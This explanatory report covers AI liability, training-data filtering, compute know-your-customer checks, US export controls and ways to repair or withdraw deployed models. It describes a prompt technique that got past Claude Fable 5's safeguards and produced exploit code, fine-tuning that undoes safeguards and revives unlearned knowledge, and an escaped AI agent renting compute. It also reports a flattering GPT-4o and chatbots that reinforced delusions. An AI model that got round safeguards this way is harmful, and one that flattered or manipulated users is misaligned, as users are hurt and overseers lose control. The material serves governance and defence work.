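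For insurance to encourage a safeguard, the insurer has to know whether the safeguard is in place and how much it helps. Otherwise, insurance can weaken a company's reasons to take care, because someone else will pay (Shavell, 2008). Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and may find catastrophic AI risks impossible to insure. Some insurers are testing cover for losses caused by chatbots' invented facts (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*), but those losses are much smaller and easier to measure.

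The nuclear industry had a similar problem. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to buy insurance and limited their liability, which in effect left the public to bear any costs above the limit. Ball thinks a collective scheme of this kind might eventually suit catastrophic AI risks. Weil opposes it because a developer whose liability is limited has no financial reason to prevent the worst disasters. Tran questions whether taxpayers should insure a private technology that may not clearly benefit the public.

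Compulsory insurance, which Weil calls "a bit of a hybrid", also controls models before release. A developer could not release its model unless it found an insurer or raised enough money from investors to cover the risk on its own. The insurer would then do much of a regulator's work and need similar expertise.

### A reason not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that every kind of liability may discourage a company from investigating its model's dangers. An investigation creates records that a victim's lawyers can use to show that the model caused the harm or that the company knew of the risk. Knowledge of the risk can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have had the same incentive not to investigate, but Ramakrishnan considers it worse for AI because society relies on developers to discover most of the risks.

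The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose the company can pay the full $100 billion and has a 60% chance of being liable. The safeguard cuts its expected payment from $600 million to $300 million, so it is worth its $200 million cost. But the company has to investigate before it knows whether it needs the safeguard. If the records of that investigation raise the chance of liability to 90%, its expected payment with the safeguard is $450 million. The cost of the safeguard brings the total to $650 million, which is more than the $600 million it would expect to pay if it never investigated.

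Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it knew about the danger, would help only partly. Evidence that a company knew would still increase the punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would cost the company even more than under negligence. A developer might even prefer to release open weights, because victims of a cyberattack could rarely prove which model the attacker had used, while the developer's own logs might show it if the model were hosted.

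Negligence law gives companies some reason to investigate risks, since a record of careful testing is useful in court. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, the company's defence relied on the tests it had run before releasing GPT-4o. It is hard to know whether this benefit generally outweighs the danger of creating records that could be used against the company.

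Several changes to the law could help. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested requiring companies to investigate and document their risks, and treating this work as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan has since suggested making companies pay extra damages if they fail to look for harms or to hire independent evaluators, and holding directors personally liable for some catastrophes. But Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, with independent experts checking that they do.

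This is a strong argument for combining liability with the testing duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that has to test its model cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant of the risks, although it may still be tempted to do only the minimum testing.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

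The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A company can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be an important defence for developers of new models. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. It is less clear how this exemption applies to an open-weight model that a large company gives away to attract business.

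The Directive may matter more to the hospital's patients than the AI Act does, because it applies whether or not the note-writing assistant counts as high-risk. A patient who took a wrong dose could sue the software firm, and possibly the AI company as the maker of a defective component. The doctor's failure to notice the mistake would not reduce what these companies owed the patient. But the software firm could argue that an occasional error does not make a draft defective if a doctor is supposed to correct the draft.

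The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for cases where the victim has to prove fault. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, it would have let victims demand evidence from the provider of a high-risk system, and let courts presume a link between the provider's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses a job offer to a biased AI system therefore still has to rely mainly on other EU laws and each country's own rules.

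### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states filed separate suits, but they coordinated them and share the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Florida had sued the company in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September.

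The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). These laws usually let a state seek penalties for deceptive or unfair business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. This makes a company less likely to escape penalties when it harms many people slightly. But a company accused of exaggerating its product's safety can respond by making the product safer or simply by promising less.

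Companies could have to pay large amounts for harm. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. But a payment of that size would be only about 1% of the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion.

It is too early to tell whether such cases make AI companies more careful. In August 2026, after Florida and many private plaintiffs had sued the company, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Fear of having to pay damages may have been one reason, but bad publicity and pressure from parents could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare companies or countries where the threat of lawsuits differs but the other pressures are similar.

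Current lawsuits may clarify what the law requires. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot made by Character Technologies as a product, which allowed a product liability claim to go ahead, but other courts may disagree. In a separate lawsuit, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. A trial could show whether this is true and whether a jury considers it negligent. However, most tort claims are settled, so the company pays without a court deciding how careful it should have been.

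Even a large award to the Raine family would reveal little about how liability affects catastrophic risk. The kind of harm in their case is unusually easy to trace because ChatGPT is a hosted product, and its logs can show what it told a particular person. A developer deciding whether to spend $200 million to prevent a rare cyberattack has much less reason to expect that anyone could prove its model was involved.

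## The case for acting on data, computing power and distribution

Some people would give more of the safety work to the companies that supply developers with data and computing power, and to the platforms that distribute finished models. This is because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, but a cloud company knows which of its customers rented 20,000 chips.

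Only a few companies can rent out enough chips to train a leading model, and most people who want an open-weight model get it from one of a few hosting platforms. A regulator can supervise a dozen such companies more easily than thousands of software firms and hospitals. Suppliers of data and computing power also act before the model exists, when leaving a dangerous document out of the training data costs far less than withdrawing a finished product. Developers need what all these companies provide, so a refusal puts real pressure on them.

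The claim that suppliers are few is truer of computing power than of data, because anyone can collect text and images from the web.

### A fault in a dataset that outlived its correction

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes data for AI research. Its LAION-5B dataset was a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. Developers downloaded the images and trained image generators on them, including the popular Stable Diffusion. Google used LAION's data for the first version of its Imagen model, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

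LAION filtered the dataset for illegal material before publishing it, but the filters missed some images of child sexual abuse. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers found them in 2023 by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so they did not have to look at the pictures. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images. The researchers confirmed 1,008 links that still worked.

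On 19 December 2023, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets. It had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out, and LAION (2024) complained that Stanford had known for weeks or even months. LAION then obtained about 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links, about one in every 2.6 million. Many of these links had probably stopped working. LAION released the cleaned version on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal.

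People with an old copy can clean it by deleting every link that is missing from the new version, but LAION could only urge them to do this, since it had no control over their copies. LAION also left out tens of millions of other links, so comparing the two versions does not reveal which links led to illegal images.

Correcting the dataset also did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing these models "where feasible". Runway, a company that had worked on Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from the hosting platform Hugging Face in 2024, as PetaPixel notes, but copies that people had already downloaded still worked. LAION's Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned dataset lists several models last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version came out, so their developers presumably used the old one.

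This is a good argument for checking data before anyone trains on it. Child-protection organisations had been collecting fingerprints for years, and comparing them with a dataset is much cheaper than retraining every model built on it. But removing the illegal images would not have made the image generators safe. Researchers already knew that a model can produce abuse images by combining what it has learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photos of children. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a review by a non-profit that works with AI companies and campaigners, therefore recommends keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in training data.

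### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Filtering training data could also prevent a model from learning how to do something dangerous. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can undo refusal training with a little fine-tuning. It should be harder to teach the model knowledge it never had.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for a list of terms such as "pathogen" and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents with very little computing power. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest as dangerous biology or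 ordinary science.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. For most of the training data, the team took the more cautious option and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents. They compared the one-stage and two-stage filters on a smaller dataset used at the end of training.

The team tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

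The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A software firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on medical notes could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

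The attack was quite small, though. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, and it used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run it for longer. They think the main obstacle would be finding good text to train on. The public collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its related tests, and a collection that really taught someone to make a weapon would probably be harder to assemble.

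The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and they answered well when each question came with a summary of the relevant research paper. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers itself. A person could also read the papers without the model, but a novice might need the model to explain them. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied information, so the two methods work better together. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

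Filtering also doesn't reliably change how a model behaves. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anywhere. Filtering may therefore work much better against the risk of biological weapons than against manipulation or loss of control. Researchers also found in 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

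These models were small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from general science. Filtering out information about dangerous viruses also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as a hospital's infectious-disease doctors. The company behind a hosted model could solve this by giving trusted users access to a separate database. If the model's weights were open, anyone who had such a database could connect the model to it.

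### How a cloud company could check its customers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power.

A cloud company would first estimate whether a customer could train a model above a certain size. It already knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, because it charges by the hour. The most that a customer can have computed is:

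maximum operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over that period, the chips could perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training runs typically achieve much less than a chip's top speed. At 40% of that speed, the customer would reach about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, still three times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties.

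Customers above the threshold would have to prove who owns and runs their company and say what the computing power is for. The cloud company would watch for customers approaching the threshold, perhaps with warnings at 50% and 80% of it. It would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order it to cut off anyone who broke the rules. These checks could also make it harder for an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control to rent computers, since the agent would have to pass as a legitimate company.

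In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add that cloud companies could protect models from theft and check what developers tell regulators. If a developer reported no large training runs, for instance, its cloud company's records could show otherwise. A cloud company can often tell, without reading any code or data, whether a customer is training a model or running it for users, because a large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between the chips and little to the internet.

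Automatic methods for recognising different kinds of AI job have reached 95% accuracy in research settings, but most of their alarms could still be false when the jobs being sought are rare. If a cloud company ran 1,000 large jobs and ten of them were leading training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that the cloud company ask customers to declare what they are doing, and investigate when the declaration doesn't match the job's pattern.

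A customer could avoid the checks by splitting a training run between several accounts or cloud companies. Bank customers split their transactions in a similar way when US banks had to report those of more than $10,000. Splitting is harder in AI because training works best on chips with very fast connections between them, so a divided run would be slower and more expensive. Cloud companies could compare records to catch customers who split their orders, but they would need legal guidance first, because competition law may restrict what rivals can share.

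Some of the largest developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that such a scheme could cover computing power a company uses itself. One part of a company would then be reporting on another, or a cloud company would be reporting on a customer in which it had invested billions, so outside inspections would be especially important.

### What the United States has adopted

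President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the government to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very capable models. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* set out the details in 2024. It would also have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

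Since then, the government has concentrated on keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. In 2025 guidance, it warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew their chips would train models for a company based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a much broader draft rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports the withdrawal but gives no reason for it.

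A new US rule on renting chips, explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading training run needs. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

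BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department, says that the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on chips. This aim is narrower than Egan and Heim's. A supplier may need a licence to rent 1,000 H100 chips to a Chinese hospital group that is fine-tuning a note-writing assistant, but the rule does not apply if an American company rents 100,000 chips to train a model that could write computer worms. The United States has therefore shown that it is willing to regulate rented computing power, but this rule depends on who the customer is and includes no test of how dangerous the model might be.

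### Why falling costs weaken these checks

Checks on large training runs work only while dangerous models need large training runs. Better training methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given capability. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. If the cost of training an equally capable model fell threefold each year, it would be about $600,000 after four years, which many small companies and some criminal groups could afford.

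The cost of using models is also falling, by about 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score, according to a September 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. Someone who can cheaply run an existing model has less need to train one. Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes even less computing power than training a small one. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their own filtered models used two chips for less than a day, an order no cloud company would notice.

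The government could lower the threshold as costs fall, but each reduction would cover more ordinary customers. Egan and Heim think their scheme would be cheap because it would cover only a handful of developers. The banking rules cover almost everyone, and in 2022 US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with rules against financial crime.

Customer checks can still be useful as an early warning. New abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most computing power, and later in cheaper ones. A government that knew about the first such model could use the time in between to strengthen hospitals' cyber defences or restrict dangerous biological materials. Egan and Heim accept that the threshold could rise if society became better at dealing with a danger. But the warning is valuable only if someone uses the time, which may be short because open-weight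 models are not far behind closed ones.

### What hosting platforms can do

Hosting platforms act later than the other suppliers, once a model exists. A review by Partnership on AI lists 15 ways to reduce the risks of open-weight models and suggests who could carry out each one. Partnership on AI based the review on a workshop it held in April 2024 with GitHub, which hosts software.

A platform can remove a model that breaks its rules, or make it harder to find through search. It can also suspend the uploader's account and report serious cases to the authorities. These powers are most useful against models adapted for a harmful purpose, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. The model's name, description and sample images often make its purpose clear, so the platform doesn't have to guess, as it usually does with a general-purpose model.

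The platform could also review models before making them available, and reject any whose developer has not described the training data, known faults and safety tests. This information would help a software firm choose a model for a hospital's assistant. But developers often upload many versions while they work, and checking each one would slow them down. Partnership on AI also warns that a platform that approves models in advance might start to look like their publisher, which could bring legal responsibilities.

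Some platforms and cloud marketplaces (online catalogues of models that customers can rent) also run open-weight models on their own computers, which gives them nearly as much control as the developer of a hosted model has. If the software firm rents its model this way, the marketplace can replace a version that confuses two drug names, or at least warn every customer who uses it.

Platforms have no such control over downloaded copies. They usually know more about the people who upload models than about those who download them, so they may not know whom to warn. The value of controlling platforms therefore depends on how many people download models to run themselves, which Partnership on AI says is unclear. Large models are hard to run at home. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. But small models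 run on an ordinary laptop, and a determined group could buy or rent the chips for a large one.

### Purpose, privacy and business abroad

Suppliers know much less than companies further down the chain about how people will use a model. The same chips could train a medical model or one for breaking into computers, and the billing records would look identical. Egan and Heim propose asking customers about their purpose but admit that the answers are hard to verify. A cloud company also cannot currently tell whether a developer has run a particular safety test without looking at the developer's code and data.

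That kind of inspection would expose valuable secrets. Several of the largest cloud companies develop their own models, so a developer may be renting chips from a competitor. Even the size and timing of a training run could reveal when a rival product will be ready. Some cloud companies deliberately prevent themselves from seeing what their customers are doing. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let a developer prove facts about its training run without revealing anything else, but this needs more research. For now, the government can learn who is training a large model and roughly how large it is without violating privacy, but it would have to ask the developer about the rest.

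Strict rules could also drive customers to cloud companies in other countries. Egan and Heim think the United States has some protection against this because American companies own most of the world's largest data centres and the US has great influence over the supply of chips. They still consider international agreement essential in the long run. The November 2026 rule tries to address the problem by covering American chips in data centres abroad, but it does not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself.

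Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers partly because an American cloud company can see how much computing power a customer rents and can cut off access at any time, whereas the United States cannot take back a chip after exporting it. If the rules push those customers to a foreign competitor or to Chinese chips, the United States can no longer monitor their use or cut it off.

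## Can a deployed model be repaired or withdrawn?

A developer can easily switch off a hosted model or close an abusive account within minutes, but it cannot take back an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Even a hosted model can have faults that are hard to fix. For example, permanently removing dangerous knowledge from its weights may cost more than half as much as training it again.

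*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for developers whose model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how much people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. The plan uses a distinction from cybersecurity between containment, which stops harm from spreading, and remediation, which deals with the cause. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous virus, the developer can contain the harm by closing that person's account, but remediation means changing the model so that it cannot help anyone else do the same, which usually takes much longer.

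### Blocking users and filtering requests

Blocking an account is the quickest repair, and it costs the developer little more than the customer's fees. But it does not change the model, so the same person can return under another name, and other people can try the same thing. If the developer does not know who is misusing the model, it can cut off everyone except customers on an approved list, such as hospitals and power companies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest preparing that list before anything goes wrong.

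The developer can also limit how many requests each user sends per hour. This helps against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced propaganda, but not against someone who needs only one good answer.

A filter takes longer to build. It is often a small, separate model called a classifier. The developer collects examples of the requests it wants to stop, along with similar harmless ones, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. This takes much less computing power than retraining the main model. But the main model is unchanged, so a request that gets past the filter works as well as before.

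Some filters are simpler still. If a hospital's note-writing assistant confuses two drug names, the software firm can add a rule that highlights either name in a draft and asks the doctor to confirm it. The firm could do this in a day or two without waiting for the model's developer. The model would still make the mistake, but fewer of these errors would reach patients' records.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

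Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence.

On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, used either product inside or outside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off access for everyone.

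The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could use one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful product. A senior official said Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. The government had told the company before the release that it would be the first test of the new executive order on AI.

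A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the government had asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes but had given no details, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. The company argued that if governments withdrew models for this sort of reason, developers could hardly release any new ones. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

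Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from competitors. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 kept very little from criminals. However, Anthropic ran this comparison itself and tested only the technique in Amazon's report. If the workaround gave access to everything Mythos 5 could do, the comparison misses the main danger.

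Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on 30 June, after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The classifier may have taken less time than that to build, because the 19 days also included tests and negotiations.

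The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic didn't say how many more, but a small increase affects many people when a product is popular. If programmers sent 20 million harmless requests a day and the filter blocked one more in every 500, it would interrupt them 40,000 more times a day. Passing the blocked requests to an older model makes the interruptions less annoying but doesn't remove them.

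Anthropic's account mentions no change to the main model, so this was a repair for one technique. The company expects people to find other techniques and thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to them. A filter of this kind therefore needs continual maintenance. Anthropic has set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and has invited outside researchers to submit new techniques.

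Better preparation could have made the suspension much narrower. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, presumably because a short list of known organisations was easier to agree on than millions of anonymous users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a developer keep serving some customers under a similar order, but would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy.

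### Going back to an earlier version

If an update causes a fault, the developer can bring back the old version. This requires no new training, because the developer still has the old weights and only has to route users' requests to the old version.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in May that it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other training that kept flattery in check.

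ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, but that did not prevent a quick repair. It may even have helped, because so many users noticed the change and posted examples within hours. Users would not have found a rare or hidden fault so quickly.

Rolling back a model doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. Adam Raine, the teenager whose family is suing OpenAI, died two weeks before the April update. If the family is right about what GPT-4o did, the rollback restored a model that was already dangerous to some people.

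### Further training

When no earlier version is free of the fault, the developer can fine-tune the model. To stop it from confusing the two drugs, the AI company would collect or write many notes that mention them, train the model on the correct versions, and test it again. The training might take only hours or days. Testing takes longer because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change can make it worse at something unrelated. The update that made OpenAI's model flattering was also a round of further training.

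Further training works well for ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two drugs, because nobody will try to bring them back. But some people want to restore dangerous abilities. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that training a model on people's preferences steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Someone who finds the right prompt or can fine-tune the model may be able to recover that ability.

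### Unlearning, and how long it lasts

Researchers have therefore tried to remove particular knowledge from finished models, which they call machine unlearning. The usual method is more training, with the aim of making this total as small as possible:

*forget loss* + *λ* × *retain loss*

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the material it should forget, and the retain loss, weighted by *λ*, is low when the model still does well on everything else. Some methods push the model's answers away from its original ones, some scramble its internal processing of the subject, and others train it to reply that it doesn't know.

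*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The unlearning took only 125 training steps, so it needs little compute. Two well-known methods, NPO and RMU, both reduced the model's score on four-option questions to 27–28%, barely better than guessing. But after NPO, the model answered an open question on the subject with gibberish, and it scored 46% on a general knowledge test, compared with 60% after RMU. A developer that looked only at the four-option questions would have thought the two methods worked equally well.

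Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again. A hundred steps on the forgotten material brought some of it back, and 250 steps on unrelated maths and language exercises brought back less. Methods designed to withstand further fine-tuning generally lasted better, although one of them, TAR, made the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

Fine-tuning a model on maths exercises can revive knowledge of biology that it was trained to forget. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of this effect to syntax. Harmless text on another subject can bring back forgotten material if its sentences have a similar structure to that material. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore can't prevent this just by checking what their data is about.

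Compressing a model can have the same effect. Companies often store each weight less precisely so that a model needs about a quarter as much memory. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that this can bring back up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. In its own tests, some knowledge returned after every standard method, though much less of it. Fan and colleagues found that compression revived a lot of what NPO had removed from a model trained on a set of books, but none of the removed biology knowledge. Developers should therefore test the compressed version they intend to release.

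Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that fine-tuning a model on the forgotten material may teach it the subject again from scratch, in which case a good score afterwards doesn't show that the model had kept the knowledge.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give strong evidence that a model can score perfectly on a test of behaviour and still retain the knowledge it was meant to lose. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its answers in both languages were practically the same as the English-only model's. When they trained both models on the same Korean data, the formerly bilingual one learned much faster. Since the data was the same, the difference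 must come from Korean that was still in the weights.

### Making the removal last

Lee and colleagues also found that knowledge can be removed better by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They trained a new model with random weights to imitate a model that had "unlearned" Korean. The new model picked up the English but not the hidden Korean, and it was much slower to learn Korean afterwards.

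Training a new model is expensive, so the team tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They changed every weight according to this rule:

*new weight* = (1 − *α*) × *old weight* + *α* × *β* × *random number*

If *α* is 0, the model stays the same. As *α* approaches 1, less of the old model remains, and *β* sets the size of the random part. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. More damage makes the removal last longer, but the repair takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning the material as well as a model never trained on it, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing power as training such a model from scratch.

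This is a substantial saving, but the repair is still expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At the same proportions, repairing it would cost about $290–390 million. Lee and colleagues' language model had only 100 million weights, so the figure for a large model could be quite different.

Other researchers prepare for removal while they train the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for biology. During training on biology articles, only that part could change, and the team later set that part's weights to zero. Restoring the knowledge then required fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment required as much fine-tuning. The method made training about 6% slower.

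Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version of the method, developed with the company AE Studio. The model has separate compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language that stands in for specialised code. The developer can turn each compartment on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A hospital's infectious-disease doctors could use a version with the virology compartment on, while the public used one with it off. The method worked in models with up to 5 billion weights, and better in the larger ones. Anthropic has not used it in any of its products.

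If the method works in the largest models, a developer could remove a dangerous subject from a hosted model almost immediately. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training, so there will be no compartment for a danger nobody expected. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general science to separate.

### Retraining from the start

A developer can instead filter out the material that caused the fault and retrain the model, which takes weeks or months and means paying for training again. This is the most thorough repair for dangerous knowledge but, like any data filtering, it is less reliable for correcting behaviour such as flattery or deception.

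The result is also a different model, with its own faults. The software firm would have to rewrite some of its instructions and test the hospital's assistant again, and might find that the new model handles the two drug names correctly but misspells patients' surnames. A developer is therefore more likely to add a filter and wait until its next model to fix the underlying fault, as long as the filter keeps working until then.

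### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

A hosted model is easy to switch off. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. In 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a scientific-writing model that invented facts, after three days. But as O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out, hardly anyone depended on these products yet. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses build on them, especially in sensitive work.

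Suppose 500 doctors each see 20 patients a day, and writing a note without the assistant takes three extra minutes. If the hospital stops using the model, it loses 500 hours of doctors' time every day. Some patients will wait longer, and tired doctors will make mistakes of their own. A sudden withdrawal could do more harm than an occasional confusion between two drugs, particularly if doctors already know to look out for it.

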